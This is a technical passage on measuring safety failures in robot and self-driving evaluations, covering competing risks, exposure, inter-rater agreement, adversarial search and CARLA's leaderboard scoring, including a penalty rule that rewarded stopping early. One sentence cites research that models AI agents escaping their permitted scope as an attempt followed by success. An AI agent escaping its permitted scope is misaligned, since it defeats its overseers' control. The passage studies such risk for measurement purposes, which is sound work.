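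A count of events can also depend heavily on a single task. Rasouli and colleagues compared two policies, RLC and Comet, on 20 tasks and counted violations involving the objects the robot was supposed to handle, such as dropping a plate or tipping a mug over. RLC averaged 0.53 violations and Comet 0.59. Comet's average includes 4.8 violations on a bacon-cooking task, about two fifths of its total across all tasks. On the other 19 tasks, Comet averaged 0.36 and RLC 0.55, which reverses their order. If the evaluators had counted runs with at least one violation, the bacon task could have contributed at most 1 to the total.

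### Deciding which hazard caused a failure

None of the four tallies shows whether brushing the wall made the robot fall. The robot may have lost its balance because its hand caught, or it may already have been tipping over and reached out for support. The log gives the order of events, which is not enough to establish that one caused another.

In a simulator, engineers can test whether hitting the wall caused the fall by restoring the robot's state just before the contact and running the episode again without the wall. If the robot still falls, the wall probably wasn't the cause. One replay may not be enough, because a simulator can give different results from the same starting point. When Rasouli and colleagues reran RLC from its published files and random seeds, the scores on three tasks differed from the posted ones by more than 27%. They suspect small changes in lighting, shadows or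 the appearance of objects. Several replays with the wall and several without it would give a fairer comparison.

Most evaluators assign labels without replaying anything. The easiest method is to use the name of the first test that came out true. This gives the same label every time someone processes the log, so nobody has to check whether two people agree. However, the label describes the outcome rather than its cause. "Fallen" means that the torso tilted too far, which could be caused by a slippery floor, a push or a bad motor command.

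A person watching a recording can go further and choose one dominant cause, but when two causes contributed, even careful reviewers may choose differently. One might label the invented episode "balance" because the robot fell, while another might label it "wall" because the trouble seemed to start there, so their tables would differ. Written rules with examples can reduce such differences. For instance, a rule could require reviewers to name the earliest event without which the failure would not have happened.

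Evaluators can avoid having to choose a single cause by allowing several for each failure. In *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans*, Chandaka, Wang and colleagues (2025) named up to three causes for each failed episode. Their robot had to find a particular room in a large building within 15 minutes by reading signs and asking people for directions. It decided where to go next using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, rather than a reinforcement learning policy. Most of the labels identify the part of the system that went wrong, such as object detection or path planning.

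Those labels help the engineers decide what to repair, but they leave out the outcome. An episode failed if the robot collided with something or ran out of time, and the breakdown combines the two. A planning error that made the robot run out of time is therefore counted the same way as one that made it hit a wall. Anyone assessing safety needs a second column that records which of the two happened. In their discussion of the failures, Chandaka and colleagues don't mention checking whether a second person would have named the same causes.

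Rasouli and colleagues divided 500 recordings of RLC, covering 50 household tasks with 10 runs of each, among eight robotics experts. The experts looked for the cause of each error in each part of a task, and the researchers then grouped the failures into ten categories. With this method, experts can find problems that nobody has written a test for, such as runs in which the robot carried a shoe to the kitchen and put it in the fridge.

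The paper reports no check on agreement between the experts. Unless two or more experts independently label the same recordings, nobody can tell whether a difference between two tasks comes from the robot or from the expert. The ten categories also mix outcomes, such as "collision", with causes, such as "semantic confusion", in which the robot mistakes one object for another. If the robot mistakes a box for a plate and knocks it off the table while reaching for it, both labels fit.

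A check on agreement need not be expensive. Two reviewers label the same sample of failures separately, and the evaluator compares the results. The raw percentage of matching labels can look good by chance when one label is common, so evaluators often use Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected if each reviewer assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose that two reviewers label 100 failures as falls or collisions. Each calls 80 of them falls, and they agree on 80 of the 100. Chance alone would give $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, so kappa is $(0.80 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no better than chance. The 80% sounded much better than it was, and in this example the reviewers might agree on only 10 of the 20 failures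 that each of them called collisions.

Software can also group failures by finding episodes with similar measurements before they end. This is quick and might reveal a pattern that no one expected. However, people still have to name the groups, and a group may reflect walking speed or the shape of the room rather than a hazard. To check for this, reviewers can label some of the episodes without seeing the groups, then compare their labels with the groups. Rerunning the software with the same settings only tests whether the grouping is repeatable.

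In a separate set of measurements, Rasouli and colleagues use rules based on consequences rather than causes. A supporting object, such as a table or a chopping board, counts as disturbed if it falls or moves more than 10 cm. Contact alone does not count, because a robot may have to touch a table to pick up a cup. A violation counts the same whether it came from a collision, a poor grip or an unsafe movement. This works well for a safety count because the evaluator can use the rules to record what happened and record the experts' opinions about why separately.

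### Shares, rates and phases

Chandaka and colleagues report the frequency of each cause as a percentage, and the meaning of those percentages depends on the denominator. The robot succeeded in 7 of 12 trials in real buildings and 8 of 14 in a simulated hospital, so it failed five times in the real buildings and six times in the simulation. The real-world percentages are consistent with a total of 15 named causes, three for each failed trial. If each cause is named at most once per trial, multiplying its percentage by 15 gives the number of failed trials in which it appeared.

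| Cause | Real: percentage given | Real: failed episodes, of 5 | Simulated: percentage given | Simulated: failed episodes, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect detection | 33.33% | 5 | 21.43% | 3 |
| Missed detection | 26.67% | 4 | 21.43% | 3 |
| Reasoning | 20.00% | 3 | 7.14% | 1 |
| Wrong information from a person | 13.33% | 2 | 0.00% | 0 |
| Mapping or localisation | 6.67% | 1 | 14.29% | 2 |
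| Path planning or control | 0.00% | 0 | 28.57% | 4 |

Incorrect detection makes up a third of the named causes in the real buildings, but on these counts it contributed to all five failures, and so to 5 of the 12 trials, or 42%. The first figure is a failure share and the last is a failure rate.

A failure type's share of the causes can rise even if that failure doesn't become more frequent. If engineers eliminated both kinds of detection error and nothing else changed, six named causes would remain in the real buildings. Reasoning errors would rise from 20% to 50% of the causes but would still occur in 3 of 12 trials. Someone comparing only the shares might conclude that the robot's reasoning had become worse.

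The simulated percentages add up to only 92.86%, or 13 out of 14. The table may omit one of 14 named causes, or Chandaka and colleagues may have divided 13 causes by the 14 trials. The counts are the same either way, but 28.57% is a share of causes in the first case and the rate of planning or control failures per trial in the second. Printing the counts beside the percentages would have shown which is correct. With so few failed episodes, it would also have discouraged readers from overinterpreting small differences.

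Evaluators also need to state which phase of a policy's training or use their failure count covers. A policy in training keeps changing and often tries random actions to learn, so a robot may fall far more often during training than it does with the finished policy. Suppose a robot falls 900 times in its first million training steps and 100 times in the next nine million. Its rate is 100 falls per million steps over the whole of training, but about 11 per million over the last nine million. Some methods also let the robot practise in a pretraining phase before the main task, and a count that starts with the main task leaves out any falls during pretraining.

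Both figures have a use. The falls during training matter to a laboratory that trains on a real robot and has to repair it, while a future user cares about the finished policy. Ray and colleagues report a measure for each. For training as a whole they use the cost rate,

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{total number of training steps}},$$

and for the policy at a given point they use the average total cost per episode, which they compare with the cost limit. They acknowledge that a very long training run can average away a bad beginning.

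In their results over 18 tasks, the two measures ranked two training methods in opposite orders. Both methods raise the penalty for unsafe behaviour while the agent is over its cost limit and lower it when the agent is under. One builds on PPO and the other on TRPO, a related algorithm. At the end of training, the TRPO version exceeded the limit by less, scoring 0.018 compared with 0.026 for the PPO version, on a scale where ordinary PPO scores 1. Over all of training, the PPO version had the lower cost rate, 0.245 compared with 0.265. These gaps are small, and each method had only three training runs per task. The measures also differ in more than the period they cover, because the first ignores any cost below the limit. Even so, a paper that reported only "fewer violations" could have named either method as the safer one.

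## Estimating how often each hazard causes failure

An evaluator can estimate how often each hazard causes failure from a log that records how each episode ended and at which step. For a walking robot that can fall over or enter a pit, the simplest estimate for the pit is the number of pit entries divided by the number of episodes. But a robot that falls at step 50 cannot enter the pit at step 200, so the result depends on how often the robot falls as well as on how it behaves near the pit. Statisticians call failures that rule each other out competing risks. Many methods for handling them come from medicine, where a patient who dies of heart disease cannot later die of cancer.

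### Rates and incidence

Let $r_k(t)$ be the per-step failure rate for failure $k$ at step $t$, among episodes still running. The cumulative incidence $F_k(T)$ is the share of episodes that have ended in failure $k$ by step $T$:

$$F_k(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_k(t)\,S(t-1), \qquad S(t-1) = \prod_{j=1}^{t-1}\Big(1-\sum_m r_m(j)\Big)$$

Here $S(t-1)$ is the chance of surviving all earlier steps, and the sum over $m$ covers every way an episode can end, including success. Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) give the same relationship for continuous time in *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, with an integral in place of the first sum.

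Suppose that at every step the robot has a 0.004 chance of falling and a 0.001 chance of entering the pit, and that nothing else ends an episode before the limit of 1,000 steps. When the rates are constant and add up to $r$, the sum has a short form:

$$F_k(T) = \frac{r_k}{r}\left[1-(1-r)^T\right]$$

This gives $0.2 \times (1 - 0.995^{1000})$, or 19.9%, for the pit. The engineers then retrain the policy and cut the fall rate to 0.0005, while the pit rate stays the same.

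| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fall rate per step | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| Pit rate per step | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Episodes that end in a fall | 79.5% | 25.9% |
| Episodes that end in the pit | 19.9% | 51.8% |
| Episodes still running at step 1,000 | 0.7% | 22.3% |

The robot is no more likely to enter the pit at any given step, but it now walks for 518 steps on average instead of 199, so pit entries have more than doubled. The pit's share of all failures has risen from 20% to 67%.

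Sierra and colleagues describe the opposite case, an imaginary cancer therapy that raises the risk of cardiovascular death. It would reduce the number of cancer deaths even if it did nothing about the cancer. Likewise, a retrained robot that fell more often would enter the pit less often, and an evaluator who looked only at pit entries might conclude that the engineers had solved the pit problem.

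Both measures are valid. If the retrained robot runs for 1,000 steps, it has a 51.8% chance of ending up in the pit. But the rate is the better measure of whether retraining changed its behaviour near the pit.

Reaching the goal is also a competing event, because a robot that has reached it is no longer at risk. With the original rates, a policy that needs 200 steps to reach the goal would enter the pit in 12.7% of episodes, and one that needs 400 would do so in 17.3%. The faster policy has fewer failures per episode because it spends fewer steps at risk, although its risk at each step is the same.

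### From a log to an estimate

An episode that reaches the time limit is censored, since nobody saw what would have happened later. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, treats timeouts as censored and separates them from hard failures, although it measures the time to a successful object placement rather than the time to failure. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) audited 102 evaluations of AI agents and found that 79 did not separate running out of budget from failure.

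Some episodes stop before the limit, perhaps because the laboratory closes or a computer crashes. The standard way to use these incomplete records is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) gives it in terms of simple counts:

$$\hat F_k(T) = \sum_{t \le T} \hat S(t-1)\,\frac{d_k(t)}{Y(t)}, \qquad \hat S(t) = \prod_{j \le t}\frac{Y(j)-d(j)}{Y(j)}$$

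$Y(t)$ is the number of episodes still running just before step $t$, $d_k(t)$ is the number that end in failure $k$ at that step, and $d(t)$ is the number that end in an event of any kind. Censored episodes are removed from $Y(t)$ but not counted in $d(t)$. For example, a log might contain ten episodes, three of which stop early, just after step 200, when the laboratory closes.

| Step | Still running | What happens | $\hat S$ before the step | Added to falls | Added to pit entries |
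|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 falls | 1.00 | 1.00 × 2/10 = 0.20 | |
| 200 | 8 | 3 runs stop early | 0.80 | | |
| 300 | 5 | 1 pit entry | 0.80 | | 0.80 × 1/5 = 0.16 |
| 400 | 4 | 1 fall | 0.64 | 0.64 × 1/4 = 0.16 | |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 timeouts | 0.48 | | |

An estimated 36% of episodes would end in a fall and 16% in a pit entry, and the remaining 48% would reach the time limit. Dividing the raw counts by ten gives 30% and 10%. These figures are too low because they treat the three interrupted runs as if none would have failed later. The correction makes no difference if every episode runs until it fails, succeeds or reaches the same time limit. *Handling time-dependent exposures and confounders when estimating attributable fractions* (2020) shows that without censoring the estimator equals the simple proportion of cases. An evaluator who uses a simulator with a single time limit can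 therefore divide the number of failures from each hazard by the number of episodes.

A common mistake is to treat falls as censoring and estimate pit entries with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which is meant for a single kind of event. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2019) explains that this accounts for censoring but not for competing risks, while the plain proportion does the reverse. In the ten-episode log, the Kaplan–Meier method gives 20% for pit entries instead of 16%. Klippert, Friedrich and Pauly (2026), in *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings*, cite a medical study in which standard methods substantially raised the estimated risk of depression because they treated people who had died as still able to become depressed.

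The error grows when the competing failure is common. For the original robot, Kaplan–Meier would put pit entries at about 63.2% instead of 19.9%, and falls at 98.2% instead of 79.5%. The two Kaplan–Meier estimates add up to 161% of episodes, which is impossible. Correct incidences add up to the total risk of any event, a property that *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (2026) calls the overall risk decomposition identity. Readers can use this property to check a published table quickly.

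All these methods assume that censoring is unrelated to the risk of failure. A limit fixed in advance meets this condition, as Bouke points out, but a stop that depends on how the run is going may not. If an operator grabs the robot whenever it starts to wobble and logs those runs as censored, the calculation treats them as typical of the runs that continued, so the estimated fall rate will be too low.

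Failure rates can also change during an episode. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) fits a logistic regression to the time of a language-model agent's first claim, which ends the episode. Runs that reach step 20 are censored. Each step has its own baseline odds, which the experimental conditions raise or lower. An evaluator could use the same method for falls, with floor slope or walking speed as a condition, to distinguish a policy that falls at its first step from one that slowly loses its balance.

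### What would happen without falls

Engineers about to fix the falls may want to know how often the robot would then enter the pit. They can't tell from the log alone, because nobody saw what the robot would have done if it hadn't fallen.

Suppose the pit lies at the far end of the room. In 100 episodes, 40 robots fall on the way there, 20 enter the pit and 40 walk past it. If the 40 that fell would otherwise have behaved like the 60 that arrived, a third of them would have entered the pit, and the total number of pit entries would be about 33. But they may have fallen because their cameras gave a poor view of the floor, in which case all 40 might have walked into the pit, for a total of 60. Or they may have fallen because they were turning sharply to avoid the pit, in which case none would have entered it and the total would stay at 20. The log is consistent with any total from 20 to 60.

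We can imagine that every episode has a hidden time for each failure and that the log records only the earliest. Monterrubio-Gómez, Constantine-Cooke and Vallejos (2022) state in *A Review on Competing Risks Methods for Survival Analysis* that, in general, nobody can work out the separate distributions of such times without assumptions that the data cannot test, such as independence between the times.

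The 63.2% from the Kaplan–Meier calculation depends on that assumption. Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026), in *The Loss or the Architecture?*, describe such a figure as the risk in a world where the other causes do not exist. For the walking robot, the figure would be right if eliminating falls left the pit rate at 0.001 per step, including for the robots that used to fall. Without that assumption, the risk could be anywhere from 19.9% to 99.3%, given the original incidences. Retraining could also change the pit rate by changing the robot's gait or route.

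### Separating the failure rate from the opportunity to fail

The easiest remedy is to report exposure, meaning the steps, distance or encounters during which a failure could have happened. In 1,000 episodes, the original robot would enter the pit about 199 times in 199,000 steps, and the retrained robot about 518 times in 518,000 steps. Both robots would enter the pit about once per 1,000 steps, so retraining did not raise the rate per step.

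Steps are a poor unit, however, when the danger is in one place. Suppose the pit is 300 steps along a 400-step route, and a robot that reaches it has a 10% chance of walking in, whichever policy it uses. Falls are the only other kind of failure.

| | Fall rate 0.004 per step | Fall rate 0.0005 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reach the pit | 30% | 86% |
| Episodes that end in the pit | 3.0% | 8.6% |
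| Pit entries per 1,000 steps | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Pit entries per arrival at the pit | 10% | 10% |

Only the last row shows that the two policies behave identically at the pit. Bouke makes a similar separation for AI agents, splitting the chance that an agent escapes its permitted scope at a given attempt into the chance that it tries and the chance that the attempt succeeds. For the robot,

$$r_{\text{pit}}(t) = P(\text{near the pit at } t)\times P(\text{enters it} \mid \text{near it at } t)$$

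where both probabilities apply to episodes still running. If the robot is near the pit on 2% of its steps and enters on 5% of those, the rate is 0.001 per step. To estimate the two parts separately, the evaluator has to log how often the robot comes near the pit, including the times when nothing goes wrong.

Evaluators can also let the episode continue after a violation that does not disable the robot, as Agarwal and Raghunathan did with their robot arm. The evaluator can then observe a fall that follows a touch on the wall, though a fall still prevents any later touches from being observed. Monterrubio-Gómez and colleagues call this one-way arrangement semi-competing risks and illustrate it with heart attacks and death. Continuing also yields more failures per episode, but these are not independent. A robot that has just bounced off a wall may be unsteady for the next second, so five failures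 in one episode provide less information than five in separate episodes.

The third approach is to test each hazard from fixed starting states, for example by placing the robot one metre from the pit and facing it, so that an early fall cannot prevent the encounter. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, started their simulated factory robot in three positions: crossing a worker's path, facing the worker, and behind the worker. Such tests directly estimate the chance of failure per encounter and allow a fair comparison between two policies, since both face the same situation. They do not measure how often encounters happen in ordinary use, so a policy would score no better for planning routes that keep it away from pits.

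Reporting exposure to each hazard is usually the best place to start because it adds only one column to the results table. Starting episodes from fixed states is worth the extra work when a hazard is rare or when the policy must get past another hazard to reach it.

### How much a small count can show

Suppose that the robot completes 50 independent episodes without entering the pit. If the true chance per episode is $p$, the chance of seeing no entries is $(1-p)^{50}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

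$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} = 5.8\%$$

The test has therefore not ruled out a rate of one pit entry per 17 or 18 episodes. The evaluator would need 299 episodes without an entry to bring the upper bound on the entry rate below 1%. The calculation requires independent episodes, so fifty runs of a deterministic simulator from the same starting state count as one.

The evidence is even weaker if the robot rarely encountered the hazard. If it came near the pit in only 10 of the 50 episodes, once in each, the upper bound on its chance of entering the pit per encounter is 25.9%.

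Splitting failures by hazard makes each count smaller and each estimated rate less precise relative to its size. With 20 failures in 100 episodes, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval, runs from 13.3% to 28.9% for the total failure rate, so its upper end is about twice its lower end. If the 20 failures divide equally among four hazards, the interval for each hazard runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, and its upper end is about five times its lower end. Comparing hazards therefore takes more episodes than estimating the total failure rate.

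Counting failures separately for each hazard gives evaluators more chances to find a difference that is not there. Suppose they compare two equally safe policies on 20 hazards, using independent tests that each have a 5% chance of a false finding. The chance of at least one false finding is then 64%. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold for each test to 0.25%. This also makes real differences harder to detect, so evaluators have good reason to choose the few hazards that matter most before looking at the results.

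More episodes cannot remove the variation between training runs. Training starts from random numbers, determined by a seed, and two runs of the same code with different seeds can produce policies with different weaknesses. Suppose an evaluator trains three policies and tests each for 1,000 episodes, and they fall in 2%, 5% and 14% of them. Pooling all 3,000 episodes gives a fall rate of 7.0% with an interval of only about 0.9 percentage points on each side. That describes these three policies. For the training method, the evaluator has three observations, not 3,000, and an ordinary interval based on them stretches about 15 points on each side of 7%. With $m$ seeds and $n$ episodes for each, the variance of the average is roughly

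$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{m} + \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{mn}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance of the true fall rate between seeds and $\bar p$ is the average fall rate. Raising $n$ shrinks only the second term. A company that will deploy one particular policy can ignore the first term, but a researcher who claims that a new method trains safer policies cannot.

### Collisions and drifts in NavWAM

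In *NavWAM*, Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) compared three systems on a real wheeled robot that had to find the place shown in a photograph. NavWAM uses a single model to predict future camera views and choose movements. NWM predicts the views that would follow from many possible movements and searches for the best movements, while OmniVLA outputs movements directly. NavWAM learned from recorded journeys, not by reinforcement learning. Each system ran 24 episodes in an office, a storage room, a meeting room and a hallway.

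| | Drifts | Collisions | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NWM | 13 | 7 | 4 |
| OmniVLA | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| NavWAM | 3 | 2 | 19 |

A drift means the robot left the scene in the photograph and stopped or wandered elsewhere. A collision means it touched an obstacle or the operator stopped it for safety. Counting safety stops as collisions avoids the bias of treating them as censored, but it makes the count depend on how cautious the operator is.

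Azuma and colleagues conclude that the three systems fail in different ways. NavWAM had two collisions in 24 runs, and OmniVLA had seven in 24. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of runs as unrelated, gives a p-value of about 0.14. If the two systems had the same collision rate, a difference at least this large would appear about 14% of the time.

That test does not account for the design of the experiment. For each episode, the operator chose a start and a goal, then ran all three systems from that start in random order. A hard start may make several systems collide. A paired test allows for this by comparing two systems episode by episode, using only the episodes in which exactly one of them collided. If the two systems are equally likely to collide, each of these episodes is like the toss of a fair coin.

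The published breakdown gives totals for each room rather than the result of each pair, so the paired test has three possible answers.

| Both collided | Only OmniVLA collided | Only NavWAM collided | Paired exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |

None of these p-values is below 0.05, so the collision counts are only weak evidence that NavWAM collides less often. The same is true of the comparison with NWM, which also had seven collisions. The evidence on drifts is stronger. NWM had 13 and NavWAM had 3, which gives a paired p-value between 0.002 and 0.02, depending on how many episodes had drifts under both systems. But comparing three pairs of systems on two kinds of failure makes six comparisons, and the Bonferroni threshold of 0.008 is inside that range, so the difference may not be significant after correction. Azuma and colleagues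 also say that NavWAM had the lowest count of both failures, although it tied with OmniVLA on drifts.

NWM and OmniVLA had seven collisions each, but competing risks complicate the comparison. NWM drifted in 13 episodes and OmniVLA in three, and a robot that drifts early may never reach the obstacles it would have hit. Equal counts therefore need not mean equal collision rates. Among the episodes without a drift, NWM collided in 7 of 11 and OmniVLA in 7 of 21. The distance each robot drove, or the number of obstacles it passed, would help show whether their collision rates differ.

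Each failed episode has only one label, for the dominant kind of failure, which adds some uncertainty to the counts. In one NavWAM failure that Azuma and colleagues describe, the robot turned too far to the left, probably because of wheel friction, then drifted off course and collided. NavWAM had only two collisions, so one different label would change that count by half. The training procedure also saved only one version of the model at each stage, so the 24 episodes cannot show how much the results would differ with another training run.

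### Failures found by adversarial search

Rare failures take many ordinary episodes to find, so engineers sometimes search for them by training a second program to create situations in which the system under test fails. Huck and colleagues did this for a mobile robot that carries parts around a car factory. They used reinforcement learning to control a simulated worker, who received a reward for getting into danger. The robot had not learned its behaviour; it used a model-predictive controller, which plans movements by calculating ahead.

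The worker chose a walking speed and a turning rate at each step. Huck and colleagues tried two kinds of reward and compared the results with those of a worker who moved at random. They used three starting positions and three laser-scanner settings, with three random seeds for each combination, and allowed up to 20,000 attempts per run. They did not count collisions in which the worker walked into a stationary robot or ran into a moving one from behind.

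With the better of the two rewards, the trained worker caused more collisions than the random one in 24 of 27 comparisons. To see whether these were new kinds of failure, Huck and colleagues sorted collisions by direction, speed and the robot's control mode, which gave nine possible classes, or eight when the robot had no scanner. Without a scanner, every search method found all eight. Across the six combinations with a scanner, the trained worker found 38 of a possible 54 classes and the random worker found 35, so the trained worker had mostly found similar collisions repeatedly.

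Such a search can prove that a kind of failure is possible, and it gives engineers examples to study. The number of collisions it finds is a poor guide to how often they would happen in a factory, because real workers are not trying to get hit. The number also depends on the searcher's reward. When the reward added up the risk at every step, the simulated worker often stepped in front of the robot, triggered an emergency stop, moved away and did it again. Huck and colleagues replaced that reward with one based on the single riskiest moment, and the search found more collisions with the same robot. Collisions with the random worker do not give a natural rate either, because people do not choose their speed and direction at random.

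Evaluators can convert search results into a natural failure rate if they know how often each situation occurs in ordinary use. Suppose a search puts the robot on a wet floor in 60% of episodes, and it falls in 50% of those episodes and 0.2% of the others. The robot then falls in about 30% of all search episodes. If wet floors make up 1% of ordinary use, the natural failure rate is $0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.002$, or about 0.7%. The 1% is the difficult figure to find, and evaluators can't estimate it from the search results.

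*RoboFail* (Sagar and Senanayake, 2024) reports a "failure likelihood" that readers can easily mistake for a failure rate. Its search program changes the scene around a simulated robot arm, for example by making the table green or the cube red, and receives a reward of 1,000 when the arm's policy fails at its task. A "failure mode" here is a change to the scene, not a kind of failure such as a collision. The failure likelihood of a change is the probability that the trained program will choose it next.

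These probabilities have to add up to 1 across all the changes. If one policy fails 90% of the time under each of ten changes and another fails 9% of the time, the search program could give every change a probability of 0.1 for both policies, because each policy fails equally often under all ten. Sagar and Senanayake warn that a low value does not necessarily mean that failure is unlikely. They then write that the value can be interpreted as the probability of failure given the environment, which doesn't follow, since the true probabilities for ten environments could all be 0.9.

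Even the relative sizes of the likelihoods need careful interpretation, because a program trained to maximize reward should always choose the change that causes the most failures. If one change makes the policy fail 90% of the time and another 85%, a fully trained program could give the first a likelihood close to 1 and the second a likelihood close to 0. Sagar and Senanayake's settings included no bonus for varied choices. An engineer could use the ranking to decide which scenes to examine first, then run the policy repeatedly in each one and count the failures.

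## Combining several hazards into one score

Separate counts do not always show which of two policies is safer. If one robot falls less often and the other collides less often, comparing them requires deciding how many collisions are as bad as one fall. The designers of a public leaderboard have to decide this in advance because the leaderboard ranks all entries in a single order. *Quantitative Evaluation of Autonomous Driving in CARLA* also justifies a new score on the grounds that existing driving metrics generally offer no way to compare how serious different failures are.

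Suppose policy C has 4 falls and 30 collisions in 100 episodes, and policy D has 8 falls and 10 collisions. The limits are 5 falls and 25 collisions per 100 episodes. In the table, a higher product is better, but a lower score is better for the other rules.

| Rule | Policy C | Policy D | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 34 | 18 | D |
| Weighted sum (a fall counts as ten collisions) | 70 | 90 | C |
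| Product (× 0.90 per fall, × 0.98 per collision) | 0.358 | 0.352 | C, narrowly |
| Worst case relative to its limit | 1.2 | 1.6 | C, but both fail |

Adding up the raw counts treats a fall as no worse than a brush against the wall, which is itself a judgment about severity. The total also depends on whether the log counts each collision once or every time step of contact.

A weighted sum makes the exchange rate explicit. Policy D avoids 20 collisions at the price of 4 extra falls, so C is better if a fall is worse than five collisions, and D is better if it is not. The product also contains an exchange rate, which is harder to see. If $p_j$ is the factor for failure $j$ and $n_j$ is the number of times it happened, then

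$$\ln \prod_j p_j^{n_j} = \sum_j n_j \ln p_j,$$

which is a weighted sum. The factors in the table make a fall about as bad as 5.2 collisions, and this is why the two products almost tie.

### The worst case relative to its limit

The last rule divides each cost by its own limit and keeps only the largest ratio. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used it to compare ways of training policies under several cost limits:

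$$\text{score} = \max_i \frac{c_i}{\text{limit}_i}$$

Policy C's total for falls is 4 against a limit of 5, which gives 0.8. Its total for collisions is 30 against a limit of 25, which gives 1.2. The score is the larger of the two, 1.2, and anything above 1 is a failure, so C fails on collisions alone. Its falls result cannot offset the collisions, as it could if the score were a sum.

The rule also avoids counting one mistake twice. Yao and colleagues gave their simulated robots one cost for crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle, another for going too fast and, in the harder tasks, a third for going too slowly. A robot that goes too fast is also more likely to cross the boundary, and adding the costs would count both.

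However, the maximum ignores every hazard except the worst. If policy C's falls rose from 4 to 6, its score would stay at 1.2, even though it would now exceed both limits. The score also does not show which hazard was worst. In one of the harder tasks, a simulated ball had to follow a circular path. Two training methods built on the same algorithm scored 3.12 and 3.14, but the first earned an average reward of 855 and the second −11. The rewards suggest that the first method's ball was going too fast and the second's was making almost no progress. The published scores give only the maximum, so readers cannot use them to check this.

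Evaluators also have to state whether they average the costs before or after taking the maximum. Suppose collisions reach twice their limit in half of the episodes, with no falls, and falls reach twice their limit in the other half, with no collisions. Each average cost is at its limit, so the maximum of the averages is 1, while the average of the maxima is 2. Cost limits usually apply to averages, so only the maximum of the averages shows whether a policy meets them.

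### Penalties in the CARLA driving leaderboard

CARLA is a driving simulator with a public leaderboard for self-driving systems. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the current rules, the score for a route is $R \times P$, where $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completed and $P$ is a penalty that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

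Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is the coefficient for that type. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* used the product $P = \prod_j p_j^{n_j}$ instead.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Penalty in 2.1 after one infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
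| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A single infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount under both rules, but the scores diverge as infractions accumulate. A policy that completes a route but runs ten red lights scores 2.8 under the older rule and 20 under the current one.

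Under the older rule, a car that hit one pedestrian kept 0.50 of its score, and a car that ran two red lights kept $0.70^2 = 0.49$. If both finished the route with no other infractions, the car that hit the pedestrian ranked slightly higher. The current rule reverses that order, with 0.50 for the pedestrian collision and 0.56 for the two red lights. But a third red light lowers the second car's score to 0.45, so running three red lights still scores worse than hitting a pedestrian.

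The number of points deducted for a collision also depends on what else happened on the route. Hitting a pedestrian on an otherwise perfect route lowers the score by 50 points. After ten red-light violations, the same collision lowers it by 3.3 points, from 20 to 16.7. The final score is the average over all routes, so a system scores higher when its infractions are concentrated on a few of them. A system that completes ten routes scores about 71 if it runs one red light on each, and 92 if it runs all ten on the same route.

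$P$ also includes penalties for driving too slowly and for getting stuck in a scenario for four minutes, so it does not measure safety alone. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that collisions often block the route or lead to timeouts, which reduces $R$ as well as $P$.

### When it paid to stop driving

The product had a worse fault on long routes. Suppose that a car commits infractions at a steady rate, so that each kilometre multiplies its penalty by $I$. If the route is $L$ kilometres long and the car completes a fraction $x$ of it, the expected score is roughly

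$$100\,x\,I^{xL}, \qquad \text{which peaks at} \qquad x^* = \frac{-1}{L \ln I}.$$

Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, estimated $I$ at 0.43 for their own system and $L$ at 10.3 km. These values put the best stopping point 11.5% of the way along the route, after about 1.2 km. Their system learned by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but the formula applies to any driver. When they made the car stop early, its average route completion dropped from 68.5% to 11.5% and its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10. They say the higher score reflects no actual improvement in its driving.

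For this reason, CARLA replaced the product with the current formula in March 2025 and warned against comparing scores from the two versions. If a policy would commit infractions with a total weight of $s$ over a whole route, its expected score after completing a fraction $x$ of the route is now about $100x/(1+sx)$, which keeps rising until the end. A policy that drives badly gains little by continuing. With $s = 10$, its score rises from 8.3 at the halfway point to 9.1 at the finish.

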